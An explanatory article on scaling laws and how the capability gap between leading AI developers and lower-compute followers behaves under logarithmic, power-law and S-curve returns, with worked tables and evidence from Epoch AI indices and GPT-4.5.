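# Diminishing returns to training compute and the gap between leading AI developers and their followers

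## What is the gap between a leading AI developer and its followers?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The company that is ahead at any given time is the leader, and a developer that trails it is a follower. Leaders and followers often differ widely in how much computation, or compute, they can pay for. According to figures in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

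Some researchers expect a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to end up only a little behind, because each further gain in a model's ability requires a multiple of the compute used before. Copying narrows the gap further, because a follower can adopt methods the leader has proved and train its own model on the leader's outputs. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argued from diminishing returns alone that the abilities of rich and poor developers' models will converge. Epoch AI also considered copying, but doubted in April 2026 that it makes up for having a tenth of the compute.

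### Training compute and prediction loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). By the end of 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. A machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that many. A language model's training compute can be estimated from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of about six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, training a model with 100 billion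 parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses more compute than post-training. Over weeks or months, the developer runs an enormous collection of text and other data through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, for instance on maths problems whose answers a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from post-training and from compute used after training, when the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This complicates the claim that returns to training compute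 are flattening, because the best evidence for that claim comes from pretraining.

A model's training compute also excludes the trial runs that came before it. Epoch AI reports that experiments take up most of AI developers' compute spending, so a developer that spends ten times as much on compute as another may not use ten times as much to train its finished model.

Researchers measure how well a pretrained model predicts text by its loss. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long stretch of text outside the training data. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. No model can reach a loss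 of zero on ordinary text, because several different words can reasonably follow the same sentence.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss falls along a power law as parameters, data or compute grow. For compute the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the general form:

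$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is compute, L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to data. The second term is the reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that more compute can remove. Multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 10^−α, so each tenfold increase removes less than the one before. If the first removes 30% of the reducible loss, the second removes 30% of the remaining 70%, which is 21% of the original amount. The third removes less than 15% of the original amount, and by then compute has grown a thousandfold. The exponent α is small in most experiments on language models. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%.

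The curve is an empirical fit, and its slope varies with experimental conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats it as a local description that may not hold far outside the tested range.

### Cheaper chips, better methods and effective compute

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. The training compute of the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Most of that growth therefore comes from spending, which must rise about 3.6-fold a year.

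Algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement in methods or data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, also helps followers catch up. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2.8 a year from earlier research, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six. Together with cheaper chips, this brings costs down fast. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

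Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If an innovation lets a developer reach the same performance with a third of the compute, a 10^25 FLOP run that uses it counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute at the frontier grows about fourteenfold.

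Training compute alone is a poor guide to ability when comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took a little over a quarter of that and is far more capable. The improvement must come entirely from better methods and data, and the data may include the outputs of stronger models.

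An innovation that everyone adopts doesn't change the follower's relative position. If leader and follower both become three times as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still a tenfold difference in effective compute. Only efficiency gains that the follower gets and the leader doesn't can narrow this difference, which is Epoch AI's condition for copying to matter.

### Four senses of "the gap"

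The compute ratio, r, is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's. At r = 10, the leader used ten times as many operations. The ratio compares inputs and does not directly measure what either model can do.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment. Its measure may be the loss, the score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), or a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. The choice of measure matters because two models with nearly the same loss may still differ in whether they can do a particular job. Pilz and colleagues separate a model's performance (a hard metric such as the loss) from its capabilities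 (the problems it can solve in the world). Performance improves smoothly with compute, whereas a capability can appear rather abruptly.

The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. It is the easiest of the four to understand, but it depends on the choice of index as much as the capability gap does. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) have trailed by about four months on the ECI since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on a cybersecurity version of the index. The lag also depends on which date counts. Epoch AI records that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was published in December 2024 and released in April 2025, a difference about as long as the average lag on the ECI.

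Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. If the leader needs 10^26 FLOP to reach some capability and a follower reaches it a year later with 10^25, the compute needed has fallen tenfold, whatever the leader has done in the meantime. Estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, while earlier work on pretraining estimated about three times a year.

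Pilz and colleagues explain why this cost can fall sharply while the capability gap stays open. Better chips and methods make a given level of performance affordable to more developers (the access effect) and let any given budget achieve more (the performance effect). The leader benefits from the performance effect too, so by the time a follower reaches last year's best level for a tenth of the price, the leader has used the same improvements to surpass that level.

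Epoch AI's figures for five models that four developers released between July 2025 and January 2026 show how much the size of the gap can depend on which sense of "gap" is used.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
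| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 11 December 2025 | no estimate | 153.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Grok 4 narrowly led in July 2025, scoring just above o3's 147.3. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 1.6 points less than Grok 4 with about a hundredth of its training compute. Two weeks later OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5, which used far less compute than Grok 4. The leading model's compute fell from about 104 times Qwen3's to 14 times, but the capability gap widened to 4.2 points. By late January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had come within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its compute, so the compute needed to nearly match GPT-5 had fallen steeply in under six months. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in the meantime, and Kimi K2.5 was 5.5 points behind it, further than Qwen3 had been behind GPT-5.

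Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the confidence interval around each ECI score spans about ten points, so the changes in the capability gap could be noise. The evidence that the compute ratio fell is stronger, because even if xAI used half the compute that Epoch AI assumes, the ratio in July was above 50. Epoch AI also suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, which would explain how xAI could use so much more compute and have only a small lead.

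Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models, whereas users can reach a closed model such as GPT-5 only through its developer's services. Much of the evidence on followers comes from open-weight models, partly because their developers disclose more. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, could find parameter counts only for open-weight models. But a leading developer can also release an open-weight model. On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on the ECI, more than nine points below GPT-5. That gap exists because of what OpenAI chose to release. A lag between open and closed models therefore depends on both what developers can build and what they are willing to release.

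The two sides of the dispute over compute also mean different gaps. Gundlach and colleagues mainly consider the capability gap, measured by loss, between a developer with a fixed budget and a leader whose budget keeps growing. Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier. Both could be right, since the difference in loss might become very small while the leader still reaches each new capability first. The value of a small remaining advantage depends on the use. In algorithmic trading, a case Pilz and colleagues discuss, the gains go to whoever is better than the opponent, and a marginal edge can capture most of them.

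## How far behind does ten times less training compute leave a follower?

Suppose a leader and a follower use the same methods and the same kind of data, and the leader has ten times the follower's training compute even as both budgets grow. How far behind the follower is, and whether the gap narrows over time, then depends on the curve that links compute to capability. Researchers have proposed several curves, and the gap behaves differently on each. The tables here illustrate what the curves imply and do not measure any real pair of models.

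### Logarithmic returns

The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, k:

$$P(C) = k \log_{10} C$$

If the leader trains with C and the follower with C/r, the capability gap is

$$P(C) - P(C/r) = k\log_{10} C - k\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} r\right) = k \log_{10} r$$

The leader's compute cancels out, so the gap depends only on r. At r = 10 the gap is k, whether the two developers train with 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP or with 10^28 and 10^27. It is 2k at r = 100 and about 0.3k at r = 2.

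People who run AI companies often describe progress this way. *Three Observations*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, puts a model's intelligence at roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Those resources include training compute, data and the compute used to answer queries, so a follower with a tenth of the training compute may not have only a tenth of the others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. In that example k is 20 percentage points, and a developer with a tenth of the money is always 20 points behind. The pattern can't continue for long, because two more tenfold increases in cost would bring the score to 100%.

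Small efficiency advantages do little to close a gap that grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that is up to 40% more compute-efficient than the widely used AdamW. If the follower alone gained the full 40%, the leader's advantage in effective compute would drop from 10 times to about 7, and the gap would shrink from k to 0.85k. To halve the gap, the follower would need to be about 3.2 times as compute-efficient as the leader.

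### Prediction loss

The best-studied curve is the one for loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published what researchers call the Chinchilla study, after the model they trained for it. They described the loss of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{N_c}{N^{a}} + \frac{D_c}{D^{b}}$$

where E is the floor and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derive the best split. The number of parameters should grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and the number of tokens as C^(a/(a+b)). Both terms then fall at the same rate, and the reducible loss is a power law in compute with the exponent

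$$\alpha = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

The Chinchilla constants, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, give α = 0.155. Gundlach and colleagues use this result in the form L = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7. When the follower has a tenth of the compute, its loss exceeds the leader's by

$$\Delta L = 1070\,C^{-0.155}\left(10^{0.155} - 1\right)$$

The irreducible loss is the same for both developers, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The follower's reducible loss is always 43% higher than the leader's, because 10^0.155 is 1.43, but the gap between them shrinks by 30% each time both developers multiply their compute by ten. Both must multiply their compute by almost 90 to halve the gap.

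The table below applies this formula to four pairs of training runs. The last column uses constants from a 2024 re-analysis by Epoch AI researchers, who reported correcting minor errors in the original fit.

| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's compute (FLOP) | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Gap | Gap with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^24 | 0.143 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
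| 10^26 | 10^25 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 10^28 | 10^27 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.014 |

The corrected constants give a steeper exponent, 0.178, so the follower's reducible loss is 1.51 times the leader's instead of 1.43 times. The absolute gap in loss is still smaller, because the corrected constants also give a higher floor and less reducible loss at these scales.

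A gap of 0.061 means that the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability about 6% higher on average. Gundlach and colleagues also express such a gap as the number of tokens of ordinary text that an ideal observer, who sees the probabilities both models assign, would need to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better. By their formula, this number is about 2.65 divided by the gap. It comes to some 43 tokens for the first row of the table and 88 for the third, so even the smaller gap is detectable within a paragraph. They note that specialised text would require fewer tokens.

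The estimated gap is much larger if the fitted formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.057, which would leave the follower's total loss 14% above the leader's. For a leader with a loss of 1.84, roughly what the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives at 10^25 FLOP, the gap would be 0.26, about four times the figure in the table. Pearce and Song give a good reason to discount this larger gap. They used the Chinchilla formula, which has a floor, to simulate training runs for models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, the largest with about 1.6 billion parameters. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, and fitted a curve with no floor. The exponent came out at 0.066 to 0.069, close to 0.057. So the low exponent seems to come from fitting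 a small stretch of a curve that does have a floor, and the smaller gaps are the better guide for large models.

The lower rows of the table are extrapolations, and they probably overstate the gap if text runs short. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula was calibrated on runs with plentiful data, in which a model sees each token once. Ferbach and colleagues follow the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a run of 10^27 FLOP would train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens of text, while the follower's run of 10^26 would use 18 trillion tokens. A leader without that much fresh text has to repeat some of it, and each repetition teaches the model less than new text would. The leader runs out of fresh text before the follower does, so its extra compute would improve its model less than the formula predicts. A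 leader with better access to data, or a good way of generating it, would avoid this problem.

The fixed 43% also depends on assuming a single power law. Ferbach and colleagues describe the loss of their own models with a floor and two power-law terms that fall at different rates. If both terms are positive, the ratio of the follower's reducible loss to the leader's falls as compute grows and the slower-falling term comes to dominate. The absolute gap between their losses still shrinks.

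### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores between 0 and 100% can't follow a logarithm or an unbounded power law for long. Researchers usually describe them with an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. The standard version is the logistic curve, which is a straight line when the score is in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so a score of 50% is 0 logits, and adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

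Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds two logits to a model's score. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then always has 1/7.4 of the leader's odds of answering correctly. The gap is constant in logits, so returns are logarithmic on that scale, but in percentage points it is 46 when the two scores are centered on 50% and 4 when both are near 0% or 100%.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, reach a different S-curve by starting from the loss. They suppose that answering a question means producing T correct tokens in a row, and that the model gets each one right with probability e^−L, where L is its reducible loss. If the tokens are independent, the model's accuracy is

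$$\text{Accuracy} = e^{-LT}$$

At r = 10 the follower's L is 1.43 times the leader's, so the follower's accuracy equals the leader's accuracy raised to the power 1.43. This relationship doesn't depend on the length of the answer or the total amount of compute. The next table, again an illustration, compares the two curves and gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Leader's score | Follower's score, two logits per tenfold | Gap | Follower's score, from the loss formula | Gap |
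|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 26.9% | 4.7% | 22 | 15.3% | 12 |
| 50.0% | 11.9% | 38 | 37.1% | 13 |
| 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 | 63.9% | 9 |
| 95.3% | 73.1% | 22 | 93.3% | 2 |
| 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 | 99.0% | 0.3 |

The gap widens and then narrows on both curves. On the logistic curve, it is widest when the leader scores 73% and the follower 27%, equally far from 50%. With the same compute ratio, a follower may therefore trail by 4 points on an old benchmark and by 46 on a newer one.

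Near the top of the curve, the logistic gap is also sensitive to the leader's exact position. It is 23 points when the leader is at 95%, 6 points at 99%, and 4 points at 99.3%.

The steepness of the curve matters even more. At one logit per tenfold increase in compute, the widest gap would be 24 points, and at four it would be 76. Two logits is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy, and it is far steeper than the loss formula implies. At two logits, a developer near the top of the logistic curve halves its error rate by using 2.2 times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues report that halving the error takes about 90 times as much under the loss formula. The two curves can't both describe the same benchmark, which is a reason to look at how real scores have moved before using any single formula to predict a follower's score.

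### When the gap shrinks and when it grows

One rule covers all of these cases. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's compute, g(x) the capability that this compute buys, and ρ the natural logarithm of the compute ratio. The follower sits a fixed distance ρ behind on the x-axis, and the gap is

$$G(x) = g(x) - g(x-\rho)$$

As both budgets grow in step, x rises and ρ stays the same. The gap therefore changes at the rate

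$$G'(x) = g'(x) - g'(x-\rho)$$

This is the slope of the curve at the leader's position minus its slope at the follower's. If g is concave, its slope falls as x rises, so the slope is smaller at the leader's position and the gap shrinks. If g is convex, the slope is larger there and the gap grows. If g is a straight line, which is the logarithmic case, the slopes are equal and the gap stays constant.

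The converse also holds if the gap shrinks for every compute ratio, not just one. When ρ is very small, the gap is approximately ρ times g'(x), so it can only keep shrinking if the slope g'(x) keeps falling.

It is easy to misread this condition as ordinary diminishing returns. Diminishing returns mean that each additional operation adds less capability than the one before, so P'(C), the slope against compute itself, falls. But the slope against the logarithm of compute is

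$$g'(x) = C \cdot P'(C)$$

For the gap to shrink as training compute C grows, each additional one per cent of compute has to yield a smaller gain. One per cent is more operations for the leader than for the follower, so the gain per operation has to fall faster than 1/C. In *Generalized Convexity and Inequalities*, Anderson, Vamanamurthy and Vuorinen state the equivalent condition for positive functions in general, which is that a function is concave in log x exactly when x times its derivative is decreasing.

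The square root of compute shows the difference. It certainly has diminishing returns, since a developer must quadruple its compute to double its capability. But C · P'(C) is √C/2, which rises with C. At r = 10 the gap is

$$\sqrt{C} - \sqrt{C/10} \approx 0.68\sqrt{C}$$

and it grows tenfold whenever both developers increase their compute a hundredfold.

Here are the gaps on four curves, in arbitrary units, when the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. All four have diminishing returns to compute.

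| Leader's compute | log₁₀ C | −C^−0.155 | √C | ln(1 + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 6.8 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 21.6 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 68.4 | 2.30 |

The column for −C^−0.155 is the loss curve with its sign flipped, so that higher is better. The last column shows ln(1 + C), an example from Anderson and colleagues' paper. This function is concave in C but convex in log C, so its gap widens as C grows, but it can never exceed 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten.

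The S-curves also fit the rule. They are convex in log C below their steepest point and concave above it, so the gap rises and then falls.

Diminishing returns alone therefore don't imply that a follower will catch up. Gundlach and colleagues derive convergence from a loss curve that levels off at a floor, and their result depends largely on that floor. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a given success rate) grows as a power of compute. If so, it would behave like the square root, and the gap in hours between leader and follower would grow even though the ratio between them stayed the same. The rule also assumes that the compute ratio is fixed. If the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, logarithmic returns no longer keep the gap constant, and convergence requires a stricter condition.

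### What a gap of k is worth

Under logarithmic returns, the follower always trails by k units of capability. Whether that is a large gap depends on how much one unit is worth to the person using the model, which the formula doesn't specify. Amodei says his hypothetical 20-point steps have "huge implications in practice", but that is a claim about value and doesn't follow from the curve.

Near the top of a benchmark, a small gap in points can mean a large gap in reliability. In the last row of the logistic example, the leader scores 99.3% and the follower 95.3%, so the follower makes about seven times as many errors. Fogelson and colleagues suggest measuring reliability by the logarithm of one over the error rate, which is roughly the number of nines in a score such as 99.9%. On that scale the benchmark gap stops closing, because the error rate falls as a power of compute.

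Gundlach and colleagues also argue that a small gap can matter because many jobs consist of several steps that must all go right. With a single step, most users might not notice the difference between the leader and the follower. But if a job has ten independent steps, each as hard as a benchmark question, the leader finishes it 93% of the time (0.993 to the tenth power) and the follower 62%, so a 4-point gap becomes a 31-point gap.

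In direct competition, the follower may not gain on the leader at all as both use more compute. Fogelson and colleagues discuss board games, where studies have found that Elo ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A given difference in Elo always means the same expected win rate, so if the compute ratio stays fixed, the follower's chance of beating the leader does too. If playing strength were proportional to compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would win one game in eleven, however strong both became. Against a fixed opponent, however, the follower's disadvantage can stop mattering. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so anyone who only wants to beat a human has no use for a stronger engine.

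The gap in dollars can also grow while the gap in capability stays constant. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability and that each unit triples what customers will pay. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then always has a model worth a third as much, but the difference in dollars triples every time both scale up tenfold. *Three Observations* makes the stronger assumption that the socioeconomic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises linearly, in which case the follower's model would also be worth a shrinking fraction of the leader's. But if a task needs only a certain level of capability, such as sorting invoices correctly, customers won't pay extra for the leader's model once the follower's can do it.

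## Does measured capability really grow with the logarithm of compute?

Testing whether real models follow a logarithmic curve requires a measure that covers a wider range of ability than a single benchmark, whose scores flatten near 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by David Owen as evidence that real scores follow a rough S-curve in compute. Owen found that compute predicts scores moderately well, but that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

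### One scale from 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best reproduce the scores in the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

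where σ is the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Easy benchmarks separate the weaker models and hard ones the stronger, and models that took both kinds tie the scale together. The unit is arbitrary. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, its successor GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best available model has gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ECI is a rescaled version of the same index.

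Neither compute nor release dates enter this calculation, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute would be a finding and not something built into the index. Ho and colleagues do see a roughly straight line, which they write as

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k they needed models that differ in compute and little else. Their main analysis had three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k is 0.168, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods loses

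$$k \ln 10 = 0.168 \times 2.303 \approx 0.39 \text{ units}$$

That is about 70% of a year's progress at the frontier, and just over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The result varies considerably by family.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Cost of a tenfold cut (units) | Share of a year's frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 63% |
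| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 75% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 84% |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.39 | 70% |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.51 | 92% |

Ho and colleagues included Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 only in a variant that admits distilled models. The yardstick in the last column also changes over time. They find that the frontier's trend sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A loss of 0.39 is therefore more than a year's progress at the old pace but just over half a year's at the new one.

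Four models per family are too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. The models also used less compute than today's leading models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the largest Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25, less than a tenth of the figure for Grok 4. The family nearest the frontier has the lowest k. If k falls with scale, the gap shrinks as both developers scale up, but three families trained with different recipes can't establish that k falls with scale. Ho and colleagues can't explain the Llama 3.1 estimate and are suspicious of it.

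There is also reason to think 0.39 is somewhat too high for a well-run follower. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion. That is over 200 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 39 for the larger, whereas the usual rule for efficient training is 20. A follower choosing the best model size for its budget would probably train a larger model on less text and get more capability from the same compute than Meta did with its smaller models.

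### Comparing models from different developers

The highest k in the table comes from fitting one line through every model with a compute estimate. Ho and colleagues expect this fit to overstate k, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the slope includes the gains from both. When they add release date as a second variable, the regression implies a k of only about 0.12. They trust that less than their main estimate, because compute has risen over time and the two effects are hard to separate.

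Plots of single benchmarks have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that, for models above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rises about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Most models below that level do little better than guessing, as expected on the flat lower part of an S-curve. On the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, accuracy rises about 17 points per tenfold increase, and the scatter is much wider.

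A model trained with less compute can score higher than one trained with more. Databricks released DBRX, trained with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, in March 2024, and it scored 30% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2, released six weeks later, scored 42% with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 was trained with between an eighth and a fifth of Grok 4's compute. If k is 0.168, it should have scored about 0.3 units lower than Grok 4 on the Ho index, but it scored 0.14 higher.

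Anthropic didn't disclose the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, so Epoch AI imputed it from the model's benchmark scores. A fit of benchmark scores against compute that used such a figure would partly recover the relationship assumed in the estimate.

The slope across developers therefore describes the market at a given time. It is a poor guide to how much capability one developer would lose by training with a tenth of the compute. The few family estimates come closer to measuring that loss.

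### GPT-4.5, a tenfold jump

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, which provided something close to a natural experiment. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train the model. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, estimates about ten times as much as for GPT-4, assuming five times the parameters and twice the data. The hardware provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, and large runs achieve around 40% of that, so the total would be between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's.

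GPT-4o is the closer comparison to GPT-4.5. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) takes training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o from Epoch AI and 2.1 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, a ratio of about 5.5. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), and the last column gives the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 in logits.

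| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Gain (points) | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 24.3 | 0.99 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 17.8 | 0.77 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 27.4 | 1.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 7.3 | 0.32 |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 3.6 | 0.26 |

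At a compute ratio of 5.5, these gains range from 0.35 to 2.3 logits per tenfold increase in compute. So the two logits assumed in the earlier S-curve example are near the top of the range, and no single steepness fits all five benchmarks.

On the Ho index, GPT-4.5 is 0.32 units above GPT-4o. A k of 0.168 predicts a gap of 0.29, which is close, but the match supports this k only if better methods added almost nothing in the nine months between the two releases. OpenAI says that architecture and optimization also improved. If methods had contributed the 0.3 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the frontier, compute would account for less than 0.1 units and k would be about 0.05. The true k is probably closer to 0.168, because Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run began in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the two models' methods would have been about the same age.

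Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in remarks reported by The Decoder that GPT-4.5 performed as expected for the next order of magnitude of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the model was widely seen as disappointing. Both views can be right if returns are logarithmic, because a tenfold increase in compute would then bring a predictable gain that looks small next to its price.

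GPT-4.5 also disappointed partly because o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, beat it by 51 points on competition maths and by 23 on software repairs, though o3-mini did far worse on factual recall. More pretraining had greatly increased GPT-4.5's knowledge, but had done less for the skills that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was already improving.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

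Ho and colleagues estimated k on models from before the reasoning era, so it measures returns to pretraining. There is less public evidence for reinforcement learning. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first series of reasoning models, it published a chart of AIME accuracy against compute, once for training and once for the time spent answering. The points rise along fairly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, which means that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. The chart shows logarithmic returns at both stages, but it covers only one benchmark and comes from the company selling the models.

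Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes a rougher estimate of about one standard deviation of human ability per tenfold increase in effective compute. On competition programming and AIME, o1 scored about one standard deviation above o1-preview, and o3 scored about one above o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times o1's compute, but the ratio between o1-preview and o1 is a guess. GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT gives a similar slope. Redwood Research calls the estimate speculative, with huge error bars, and two steps in one series are too few to establish the shape of a curve. Still, they show no sign that reinforcement learning had much flatter returns than pretraining.

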